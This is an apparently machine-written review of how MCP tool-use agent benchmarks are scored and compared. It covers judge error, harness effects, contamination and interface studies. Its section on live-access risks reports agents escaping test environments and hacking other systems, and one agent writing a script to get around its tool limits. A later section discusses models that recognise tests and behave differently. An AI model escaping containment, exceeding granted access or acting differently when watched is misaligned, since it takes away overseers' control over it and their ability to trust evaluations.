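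The three judges could agree completely and still be wrong. Each receives only the final answer and the same list of facts, so an error in the list can skew all three verdicts. The audit's experts, who read whole runs, disagreed with the official verdict on 12 of 89 MCP-Atlas tasks. Comparing judges with each other helps check whether a small lead is real, but it can't replace comparing them with people.

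### Where people overruled DynamicMCPBench

Kamiński and colleagues made that comparison for DynamicMCPBench. People reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, the best model the team ran on its own hardware. Some results had more than one reviewer, so there were 975 verdicts in total.

| | People passed the run | People failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed the run | 488 | 26 |
| Program failed the run | 230 | 231 |

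The scoring program passed 53% of the reviewed runs, while people passed 74%. People confirmed 95% of the program's passes but judged half of the runs it failed to be successes, so its passes are trustworthy and its failures much less so.

The paper concludes that even the strongest agents solve only about half of the tasks, but for the one model that people checked, strict scoring seems to cause a large part of the shortfall. A lower bound that may be about 20 points too low is not much use for deciding whether an agent is good enough for a job.

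The abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 to support the scoring. According to the body of the paper, this figure measures how well the human reviewers agreed with each other about the program's verdicts. The counts in the table give a comparable figure for agreement between the program and the reviewers, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46. This is only moderate, as kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

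Strict scoring can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the program passes 50% of model A's runs and 45% of model B's. If half of A's failures are really successes, A's true rate is 75%. If 60% of B's failures are really successes, B's true rate is 78%, and B is the better model. Kamiński and colleagues checked only one model and say they can't rule out an effect on the ranking.

To test whether an LLM judge could recover valid runs that the scoring had rejected, four judges assessed whether the agent had achieved the same effect with a different tool at 4,500 failed checkpoints. Each judge accepted only about 5% to 6% of them. Unlisted alternative tools therefore seem to explain only a small part of the scoring's strictness, although a rate for checkpoints isn't directly comparable with a rate for whole runs.

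### State checks compared with LLM judges

The two benchmarks scored by programs had a combined error rate of 16%, and the two scored by LLM judges had 22%. But BFCL, which uses programs, had a higher error rate than MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge, so the audit doesn't show that either method is more accurate in general. How carefully the developers wrote the expected answers may matter as much as the method.

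One advantage of state checks is that their errors are consistent. A wrong stored answer is wrong in every run, so anyone who finds it can correct it for all later users, as Amazon and Sierra did for τ-bench. State checks also give the same run the same score each time, and they are hard to fool with a false claim of success.

LLM judges can score requests that have too many acceptable answers to list, such as a summary of the news. They can also take into account how an agent treated a customer. Their errors are harder to fix, because changing the judge or its instructions can correct one verdict and make others wrong.

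For tasks that change records, a state check is the better choice if it inspects the right things. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 office tasks, compares everything in the system before and after the run, so it can catch an agent that adds the right calendar entry but deletes someone else's. A check this broad can also fail a run over an irrelevant difference, as BFCL's check does, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which differences matter.

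Correcting a test's flaws doesn't always change the ranking much. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, many scores rose, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Scoring errors may therefore undermine claims such as "agents solve half of these tasks" more than comparisons between models that are far apart.

### A scorer that puts the state check first

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a combined scorer called Tool-Veritas. After each turn, programs check facts about the system, such as whether a file exists or a database record has the right value. The agent has to meet every requirement. If each check *g* gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the factual result for *m* checks is

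$$C = g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_m$$

A single 0 fails the run. An LLM judge then assesses only what programs can't easily check, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly or followed a policy. The judge can fail a run that passed the state checks, but it can't overturn a failed state check. If a tool call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the scorer records first-try successes separately from successes after a repair.

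The team tested six models on 70 tasks each and had experts review the 420 results:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

The scorer agreed with the experts on 401 results, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that the experts passed. The paper compares the 95.5% rate favourably with the agreement rates of 69% to 90% in its audit.

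That comparison makes Tool-Veritas look better than it should, because its tasks were easy for most of these models. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still about 0.83, well above the 0.46 for DynamicMCPBench. The design seems sound, but two of the paper's four authors work at CoreThink AI, and the team was evaluating its own product against benchmarks it had just criticised. An outside group should repeat the test on harder tasks.

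The results also provide little evidence about combining programs with a judge. The judge rejected only two of the 348 runs that passed the state checks, so almost all of the evidence is about the state checks. Tasks in which an agent makes the right change but breaks a policy would test the judge better.

Even with 95.5% agreement, the errors don't fall equally on all models. Tool-Veritas puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 four tasks ahead of MiniMax M3 and GPT-4o mini three tasks behind Kimi K2.6, while the experts gave the two models in each pair equal scores. A human check of one model, like the one for DynamicMCPBench, can't show how errors differ between models. Evaluators who want to publish a ranking should have people review a random sample of passes and failures from each of the leading models, without telling the reviewers which model produced which run.

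## Why the same model gets different scores

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% on MCP-Atlas when Scale AI released the benchmark's public tasks, and 69.8% in the May 2026 study by Bandi and colleagues. Between the two results, Scale AI had changed how it ran and scored the test. A published score depends on the scaffold, tools, judge and date as well as the model, and each of these can change it by several points.

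### What changed in MCP-Atlas

In April 2026 Scale AI revised the evaluation and re-scored every model on its leaderboard.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Limit per task | 20 turns | 100 tool calls |
| Temporary tool errors | No retries | Up to five retries, with a summary of the error passed to the model |

Scale AI's list of changes doesn't mention the tasks or the servers, though the live services behind some servers may have changed since. The May study ran Opus 4.5 at high reasoning effort with a budget of 10,000 tokens, while the original table of scores doesn't list any settings. Scale AI has not published results that test each change separately, so how much each contributed to the 7.5-point difference is unknown.

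The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three judges in the May study, still gave Opus 4.5 a score of 66.3%, four points above the original. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the three and may have been even stricter.

The old 20-turn limit also favored models that make several calls in one turn. A model that made three calls per turn could make 60 in total, while one that made a single call per turn could make only 20. The experts' recorded solutions average 9.8 steps, which left the single-call model about ten calls for errors and dead ends.

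Other models gained much more than Opus 4.5:

| Model | Original rules | Revised rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.5% | 76.8% | +17.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |

Anthropic reported the original score for Opus 4.6 and described it as slightly worse than Opus 4.5's. Under the revised rules, Opus 4.6 scores seven points higher than Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from eight points behind Opus 4.5 to half a point ahead. Someone choosing between these models based on their scores might have made a different choice three months later.

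Opus 4.7's score barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 attributes this change to the same revision, but the earlier run may already have used most of the new rules.

Scale AI's leaderboard page is also confusing because it still has some old text. The page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and Opus 4.5 as the top performer with 62.3%, but it also lists a score of 88.1% for a newer model.

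### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic reports 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, lists the same model at 77.8% in its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The two scores come from different tests:

| | Anthropic's figure | Z.ai's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Scale AI | Z.ai |
| Tasks | All 1,000 | The 500 public ones |
| Stated limit | 100 tool calls | 10 minutes per task |
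| Judge | Scale AI's updated judge | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Reasoning | Maximum effort | "Think mode", level not stated |

The choice of tasks makes the 4.4-point difference look smaller than it is. Most models score higher on the public half than on all 1,000 tasks, by an average of almost three points. If Opus 4.8 is typical, it would score about 85% on the public half under Scale AI's rules, seven points above Z.ai's figure.

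The ten-minute timeout is unlikely to explain much of this. In the May study, even the slowest model averaged just over three minutes per task, although a few long runs could have hit the limit.

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 4.4 points on Scale AI's leaderboard but by only one point in Z.ai's table. This difference could be chance, since a single score on 500 tasks already has a margin of error of three to four points.

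DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also lists scores for the public half. Four of the models it lists appear in Scale AI's results for the same tasks:

| Model | Scale AI | DeepSeek's table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 73.8% | 5.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 71.8% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 67.2% | 8.2 |

Gemini ranks first of the four models in Scale AI's results and third in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify the judge or the call limit, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

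Z.ai's card lists the same 71.8% for its own GLM-5.1, almost seven points below Scale AI's score, so developers' bias toward their own models doesn't explain these differences.

### Scores copied from other tables

Z.ai and DeepSeek report identical MCP-Atlas scores for GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Separate runs would rarely match to the decimal for three models, so at least one of the companies probably included scores it did not measure itself.

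Z.ai's figure for GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of this. According to the model card, Z.ai evaluated all the models on the 500 public tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.3%. One run of 500 tasks can't produce that score, because each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so 376 passes make 75.2% and 377 make 75.4%. In Scale AI's results, GPT-5.5 scores 75.3% on all 1,000 tasks and 79.4% on the public half.

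If Z.ai did copy the full score, its table compares GPT-5.5's score on all the tasks with GLM-5.2's score on the easier half. GLM-5.2 leads by 1.5 points in that table and by 2.5 points in Scale AI's full results, so the ranking is right, but readers couldn't have known that from Z.ai's table alone.

### Toolathlon on two harnesses

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.3% on Toolathlon with Anthropic's internal harness and 52.8% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic had replaced live financial data and changing software with a fixed snapshot, which it estimates added about three points to each Claude model's score. It also ran the model at maximum effort, while the leaderboard run used the benchmark developers' default setting.

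This matters for Anthropic's comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which led the public leaderboard with 56.5%. Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% on Anthropic's harness, a lead of 3.4 points, but the harness effect is about three points and could account for most of that lead. Z.ai's card lists the same 59.9% for Opus 4.8, next to 48.2% for its own GLM-5.2, although Z.ai says it used the benchmark's official evaluation service. If Z.ai took the 59.9% from Anthropic, the gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is probably about three points too large.

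Anthropic also found that roughly a quarter of the published tasks are impossible to complete, and left them in, so the highest possible score is about 75%. Opus 4.8's score of 59.9% therefore understates how well it does on the tasks that can be solved, where it passes about 80% of its attempts.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Opus 4.8 scored 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 on a single attempt, but Opus 4.7 solved 52.8% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 48.1% for Opus 4.8.

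### Adapters and scaffolds

Bandi and colleagues give every model the same tasks, tools and call limit, but they use a provider's own tool-calling interface when the provider recommends it. They acknowledge that the harness is not fully identical across providers. The open models in the May study also ran on the servers of Fireworks AI, a hosting company, so their scores may depend partly on how its software handles tool calls.

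Using one interface for every model wouldn't remove the problem. In MCP-AgentBench, Qwen3-235B-A22B did much better than Claude 4 Sonnet with ReAct and much worse with native tool calling.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily help either. Luo and colleagues compared the agent in Cursor, a commercial code editor, with a simple ReAct loop on MCP-Universe, and Cursor did no better. Cursor was built for programming, while most MCP-Universe tasks involve other work, such as planning routes or analysing shares. The result is a good reason not to assume that a commercial product will outperform a simple loop, but it is little evidence of how well Cursor performs on code.

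### Reasoning effort

DeepSeek published scores for its V4 models at three levels of effort:

| Effort | V4-Pro, MCP-Atlas | V4-Pro, Toolathlon | V4-Flash, MCP-Atlas | V4-Flash, Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 69.4% | 46.3% | 64.0% | 40.7% |
| High | 74.2% | 49.0% | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Maximum | 73.6% | 51.8% | 69.0% | 47.8% |

Going from no extended reasoning to maximum effort added four to seven points. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, the same change raised V4-Pro's score from 31.7% to 95.2%. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact stored in someone's database, and an agent can already reason again after every reply, which may be why agents gain less.

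A higher effort setting sometimes lowers a model's score. Under the original MCP-Atlas rules, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort. Anthropic used the lower figure in its main table to avoid cherry-picking. If another developer had reported its model's best setting, Claude would have been at a disadvantage of about three points in the comparison.

Scale AI's leaderboard also mixes effort levels. In the May study, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 ran at maximum effort, Opus 4.5 at high effort with a limited budget, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at its default setting. Opus 4.6's seven-point lead over Opus 4.5 may come partly from these different settings.

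### Limits and context

A limit that suits one benchmark can be much too low for another. Opus 4.7 averaged 26 turns per task on Toolathlon, so MCP-Atlas's old limit of 20 would have cut off many of those runs. Bandi and colleagues say that a small number of MCP-Atlas failures come from the limit even when it is 100 calls. When a run reaches the limit, they score whatever answer the model has given, while another harness might count the run as a failure.

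A model's score also depends on how much text it can read and write. DeepSeek recommends a context window of at least 384,000 tokens for V4's maximum effort, so an evaluator who allows less is not testing the model as DeepSeek intended. Anthropic found that it had been under-reporting its models' scores on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, after it fixed a bug in a zoom tool and raised the limit on each turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Outside evaluators can easily make similar mistakes.

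Some harnesses also control what stays in the model's context. Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, has its own system for managing context, so Anthropic ran the test without Claude's built-in context editing. The score measures Claude with the benchmark's system, which may work better or worse than the one Anthropic's customers use.

### Whether the model calls a tool at all

o3 Pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, passed only 44.5% of the MCP-Atlas tasks in the May study. In 40.1% of its diagnosed failures, or about 223 tasks, it didn't call a single tool. The figure was 25.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.9% for GPT-5.1, but under 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

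I roughly estimate that skipping tools may have lowered o3 Pro's score by almost 13 points. If it used tools in all the runs it passed, it solved 445 of the 777 tasks where it called a tool, or about 57%. At the same rate on the 223 tasks where it called none, its overall score would also have been about 57%. This estimate is probably too high, since the model may have skipped tools on tasks it found especially hard.

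Scale AI adds no system prompt to shape a model's behaviour. A company building a product on o3 Pro would probably add a one-sentence instruction to look things up, which might recover some of the lost points. The 44.5% score is a fair measure of the model's default behaviour, but it underestimates what the model can do when told to use its tools.

### The public and private halves of MCP-Atlas

Scale AI assigned tasks to the two halves at random. Because the halves are the same size, a model's gap between them follows from its public and overall scores:

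$$\text{gap} = \text{public} - \text{private} = 2 \times (\text{public} - \text{overall})$$

Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public half than on the other half, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. It scored 75.4% on the public half and 70.6% overall, which implies 65.8% on the other half, a gap of 9.6 points.

| Models | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (6) | +8.4 | +7.0 to +9.6 |
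| Google (4) | +5.2 | +4.0 to +6.6 |
| Anthropic (6) | +4.8 | +2.0 to +7.2 |
| Open models (3) | +3.8 | −0.8 to +6.2 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | +0.4 | |

One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that developers trained their models on the public tasks and answers. Bandi and colleagues don't accept the gaps as evidence of contamination. The public half may be easier, and chance alone could produce a gap of five or six points for a single model.

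The models' ages support this caution. At least six of the 20 models (o3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5) existed before Scale AI published the tasks, so these models could not have trained on them. Yet their average gap is 5.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the other 14.

OpenAI's larger gaps also predate the release. The gap averages 7.8 points for o3 Pro and GPT-5.1 and 8.7 for the four later OpenAI models, so publication can explain at most a small part of that pattern.

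This comparison doesn't rule out contamination in any particular model, because a developer could have trained on the public tasks and gained only a few points. A better check would track the scores of one company's models over time. If their public scores kept rising while their private scores did not, contamination would be a much more likely explanation.

### What a comparable report must state

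Bandi and colleagues recommend that evaluators always name the judge and fix its version. They also want future reports to cover speed, drift, types of failure, the public-private gap and how much the score depends on the judge. The differences between published scores suggest a somewhat longer list:

- The exact model version, its reasoning setting, and the company that hosted it if that was not the developer.
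- The scaffold, including the system prompt, the tool-calling interface and any method of shortening the context.
- The servers and their versions, any changes to them or to their tool descriptions, and the tools the model saw for each task.
- The limits on turns, calls, time and tokens, how retries work, and how the harness scores a run that reaches a limit.
- The tasks used, including which half of a split benchmark, any tasks left out, and any that are known to be impossible.
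- The number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or requires every attempt to succeed.
- The scoring method, with the judge's version and instructions and the pass mark.
- The dates of the runs, who carried them out, and the source of any score taken from elsewhere.

Results for each task would be even more useful. Other people could then compare two models on only the tasks both were tested on, or remove faulty tasks and recalculate the scores. They could also have seen immediately that GPT-5.5's 75.3% didn't come from 500 tasks.

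### One scaffold or each model at its best

Evaluators also have to say which comparison they are making. They can run every model in the same scaffold, with the same limits, to see how much difference the model makes, or run each model in the scaffold and settings that suit it best, to see what each can achieve.

Z.ai's card has both kinds of comparison for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the command-line benchmark:

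| Model | Same scaffold (Terminus-2) | "Best reported harness" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 70.7% |

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by four points in the shared scaffold but trails it by almost four in the other column. All three of GLM-5.2's rivals scored higher in the shared scaffold, so the second column doesn't give every model's best score. Z.ai ran GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no time limit and a workaround for its output cap. By each model's higher score, Opus 4.8 is first with 85%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 84% and GLM-5.2 with 82.7%.

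Research on models should use a shared scaffold, preferably with a second one to check whether the ranking depends on the scaffold, as it did in MCP-AgentBench. A company choosing a product should instead compare models using the scaffold that works best for each, since that is how it will use the one it picks. To keep that comparison fair, evaluators should give each model the same budget for tuning and for running the tasks, and report scores only on tasks that weren't used for tuning.

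## Arguments for and against making MCP tests the main basis of agent evaluation

Most organisations can afford only a few kinds of test before they choose or release an agent. MCP tests are a strong candidate for the main one because they use working software and cost relatively little. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), running Claude Opus 4.6 on business software cost $0.58 per task with MCP tools and $3.97 through a web browser. But the model completed only half as many tasks with the MCP tools as through the browser, and a test limited to those tools would not have shown the difference.

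### The case for MCP tests

MCPMark (Wu et al.) and MCP-AgentBench (Guo et al.) argue that evaluators should test agents through the interface that products use. If a company's agent will work through GitHub's MCP server, a test on that server includes its long replies and unclear tool descriptions, which hand-written tools might leave out. This is a good argument for testing on the servers a company will use, but a weaker one for relying on a public benchmark, because a model's score can change a lot when evaluators replace one server with another.

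MCP tests are also easy to renew. Kamiński and colleagues showed that software can write new tasks from a server's tool list, and a company can write tasks for its own billing system that no model developer has seen. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. If an agent scores 70% in March and 60% on a new set in June, the evaluator has to run the March version of the agent on the June tasks to find out whether the agent got worse.

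A third argument is that fixed tests become less useful over time as unrepaired faults accumulate. Buchanan and colleagues call this growing backlog "benchmark maintenance debt". Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. One task failed any agent that changed even a single byte of a database file, although the instructions didn't forbid this. Faults like this become more visible as agents improve and find valid solutions that the designers didn't expect.

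The problem extends beyond one benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues also checked 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed faults in at least 12 of the 34 tasks. The collection's developers may have introduced some of these faults when they converted the tasks to a shared format.

However, this evidence doesn't favour live tests, because wrong instructions and faulty checks can affect any benchmark, and drift is a bigger problem on live services. Buchanan and colleagues instead recommend maintaining fixed tests like software, with numbered releases and a public record of every change. MCP benchmarks can also become too easy, and the leading models on MCP-Atlas are already hard to tell apart.

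### Agents that use a screen

Many agents use software as a person does, by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much MCP tools help these agents. It used 361 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld and added 158 tools for seven applications. One tool installs a code editor extension in a single step, which takes an agent at least four steps with the mouse. At every step, the agent could use either a tool or the mouse and keyboard.

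| Model | Screen only | Screen and MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

These are success rates with a limit of 50 steps. The tools roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were poor at using a screen, but added only three to five points for the three best models. Ordinary servers might help less, because some of these tools were made from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. Jia and colleagues had o3 solve the tasks in code, then turned 72 of its solutions into tools. Reviewers later removed the tools that were useful for only one task.

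The paper also reports a "tool invocation rate", the share of tasks that the agent completed after choosing correctly between tools and the screen. This rate can never exceed the success rate, so a low value doesn't show that models rarely use tools. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 36.3%, and completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it chose correctly in 36.3 / 43.3, or about 84%, of its successful runs. Most of the gap between 36.3% and 100% comes from tasks it failed, whether or not it used a tool. The definition also helps explain why the paper finds that models with higher invocation rates complete more tasks.

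*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with MCP tools alone, which Jia and colleagues did not do. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 201 tasks in ten desktop applications, which they modified or monitored so that a program could detect success from inside them. For example, the program can detect when a debugger stops at the right line, whether the agent got there with a mouse click or a tool call.

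| Tools available | All 201 tasks | 73 easy | 83 medium | 45 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 70.6% | 90.4% | 72.3% | 35.6% |
| MCP | 53.2% | 63.0% | 51.8% | 40.0% |
| Both | 75.1% | 90.4% | 74.7% | 51.1% |

Agents with only MCP tools did much worse overall than agents in the "screen" condition. They did better on hard tasks, but by only two tasks out of 45. The screen agents could also run shell commands, so it is unclear how much of their overall lead came from using the screen.

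In nearly half of the failures where the agent had only MCP tools, the application's server lacked a tool that the task needed. An MCP score therefore depends partly on which tools the server's developer chose to include. The score is useful to someone deciding whether to use that server, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

### The same tasks through a command line

The largest of these comparisons, by Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow, covers 729 tasks on three business platforms: the company's own platform for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for business records. Each model attempted the tasks with an existing MCP server, with a browser, and with a terminal for sending requests to the platform's API, its interface for other programs. The study used state checks to score the results.

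They also tried giving the model a single general tool, `api_call`, which can send any request to the platform but can't run other commands or save files. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | MCP server | Browser | Terminal | `api_call` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 16.1% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| GitLab | 81 | 46.8% | 81.9% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
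| ERPNext | 7 | 68.9% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| All tasks | | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The `api_call` result shows that the protocol itself isn't the problem, because an MCP server could offer the same tool. The servers for ServiceNow and GitLab have many narrow tools, while ERPNext's seven tools can create, read or update almost any kind of record.

The servers had no suitable tool for 285 of the 729 tasks. On the other 444, Opus 4.6 succeeded 60.0% of the time with the MCP servers, compared with 78.8% with a terminal. Even when a tool exists, it may not accept all the information a task requires. For example, a tool for reporting an incident may let the agent fill in only a few of the dozens of fields in the platform's own form.

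Narrow tools can also hide differences between models. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, scored 31.9% with the MCP servers, five points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a terminal, Qwen scored 54.5% and Gemini scored 77.5%, a gap of 23 points. The five-point gap is the relevant one for a company that will use only these servers, but it greatly understates the difference in the two models' overall capability.

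*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested the effect of the format alone. It presented the same set of actions either as MCP-style tools or as text commands, and the same program carried out the actions in both formats. Six models attempted simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. MCP-style tools gave the higher score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and text commands did in the other ten.

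The effect was sometimes large. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% on the household chores with MCP tools and 56.7% with commands, but on shopping it did better with MCP tools, scoring 64.4 points against 59.5. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the six models on average, never differed by more than four points between the two formats. The format may matter less for strong models, but one model is little evidence for this, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the chores differed by more than ten points. The commands came from a fixed list, so the study doesn't measure the advantage of a real terminal, where an agent can combine programs or write new ones.

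A smaller study, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), found no difference in reliability between agents with MCP attached and agents with only the command line. Each agent was given the same GitHub job, which included applying a supplied fix and opening a request to merge it. In scaffolds that support both interfaces, agents completed 16 of 19 runs under each condition. Repeat runs with two of the models were also equal, at 25 of 29 each. GitHub has a mature command-line program that models know well, so the result may not apply to less familiar services.

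Their pilot experiment also gives evaluators a reason to check which tools an agent used. In 21 runs with a working MCP server and other routes open, six agents used only the MCP tools, six used only the shell, six used both, and three called no tools. Telling the agents to use the assigned interface made little difference, but removing the login details for the other route did. If evaluators leave a shell available during an MCP test, they may be measuring how well the agent uses the shell.

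Developers disagree about whether MCP or the command line is the better interface for agents. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) argues that models learn shell commands from millions of examples in their training data, while MCP gives more predictable output and a better record of who did what. In *I was wrong about MCPs*, Gospodarczyk (2026) considers the debate misguided because the two suit different uses. Command-line tools are often more convenient for a coding agent on one person's computer, but the advantage fades when an agent serves several people or runs remotely. If that is right, MCP tests represent shared business agents better than they represent coding agents.

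### Users who answer back

In most MCP benchmark tasks, the agent receives a single request and then works alone. In customer support, the agent often has to ask questions, and the customer may have to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated phone company. The agent can turn on roaming for a customer's line, but only the customer, played by a language model, can turn off airplane mode on the phone.

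A program creates each task by combining faults, such as airplane mode being on and roaming being off. The program also includes a fix for each fault and a check that the phone works afterwards, so it can confirm that the task is solvable and that no partial fix is enough. It generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. To separate technical skill from communication, Barres and colleagues also ran tests without a customer, in which the agent could operate the phone itself, and success rates were around 20 percentage points higher. All three models are from 2025 and newer ones should do better, but the gap shows how much difficulty a test leaves out if the agent never has to guide anyone.

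Evaluators can add a simulated user to an MCP test. For example, a harness could connect the agent to the phone company's servers and a simulated customer to a separate server for the phone. Making the customer realistic is harder. The simulated phone customers had an error rate of 16%, including 6% for critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% for the older retail tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) checks realism more directly by replacing the simulated customer with real people on 165 τ-bench tasks while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. Developers of an MCP benchmark with simulated users could do this on a sample of their own tasks.

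### Risks of live access

An agent with a real email account can send messages to strangers, and one with write access to a code repository can delete someone's work. An agent that can search the web may also find the answers to a published benchmark, such as the public half of MCP-Atlas. Evaluators can block the pages that hold the answers and check each run's log for visits to copies of them, but keeping the tasks private is safer.

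Agents can also reach systems outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Limiting an agent to a few tools is not enough to contain it. On 12 ServiceNow tasks in the study by Bechard and colleagues, an agent restricted to MCP tools sought data that none of them provided. One of the tools could run code, so the agent created a script on the platform that fetched the data.

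Bechard and colleagues argue that evaluators should limit what the agent's account can do. An agent that only looks things up should have a read-only account, and its container should be able to reach only the platform under test. A separate program can hold the password and add it to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees it. They acknowledge that their test setup doesn't yet work this way.

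These precautions make a live test safer but less realistic. Testers can't learn whether an agent would delete the wrong record if its account is read-only, or how it handles the open web if it can visit only a short list of permitted websites. For actions that can't be undone, such as payments or messages to customers, a simulated service is usually the better choice. Fixed tests also need precautions if their tasks download software or use the web.

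### Tests that models recognise

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This matters most for tests of how an agent behaves, such as whether it asks before deleting a file. It matters less for tests of whether it can write a correct database query, because recognising a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks.

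Real servers might make a test harder for an agent to recognise because they remove some clues, such as a search tool that returns the same three results for every query. Other clues can remain, such as an inbox where every message arrived in the same minute or a request to save the answer in an oddly specific format. The interface studies by Yan and colleagues and by Bechard and colleagues don't show whether real servers make tests harder to recognise, because they measured task completion, not whether agents thought they were being tested.

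An evaluator could measure the effect by giving a model the same requests on a real server, on a replay of that server's responses and on a server with invented data. The evaluator would count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test and compare this with records of ordinary use. A model can suspect a test without writing this down, so the evaluator should also ask it afterwards whether each run was a test. The evaluator should ask the same about the ordinary records, because a model that calls everything a test would otherwise appear to be very good at recognising tests.

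### Using several kinds of test

Instead of making MCP tests the main basis for every decision, evaluators can use different tests for different questions.

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the latest change break anything? | Fixed tasks | They cover only problems that someone expected |
| Which model does better? | Replay | It rejects some valid solutions |
| Does the result hold on the real service? | A sample of live runs | Conditions change from day to day |
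| Does the agent help the people who use it? | Data from actual use | Mistakes affect real people |

A company with a customer-support agent could run the same fixed tasks after every change to the agent's instructions or tools. It should also keep the time limit the same, because a change in the limit could look like a change in the agent. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had hit the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long.

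To compare models, the company could use replay and then try a random sample of the tasks on the live service. With 50 tasks and a success rate of about 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to catch a serious problem but too large to choose between two similar models. With 200 tasks, the margin falls to about six points.

Data from actual use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. The company could give the new agent to a random tenth of customers and compare how often staff have to take over, customers complain and someone reverses a refund. The assignment should be random because an agent that handles only simple requests will look better than one that gets the difficult cases. The company should do this only after the agent has passed the other tests, since its mistakes will affect customers.

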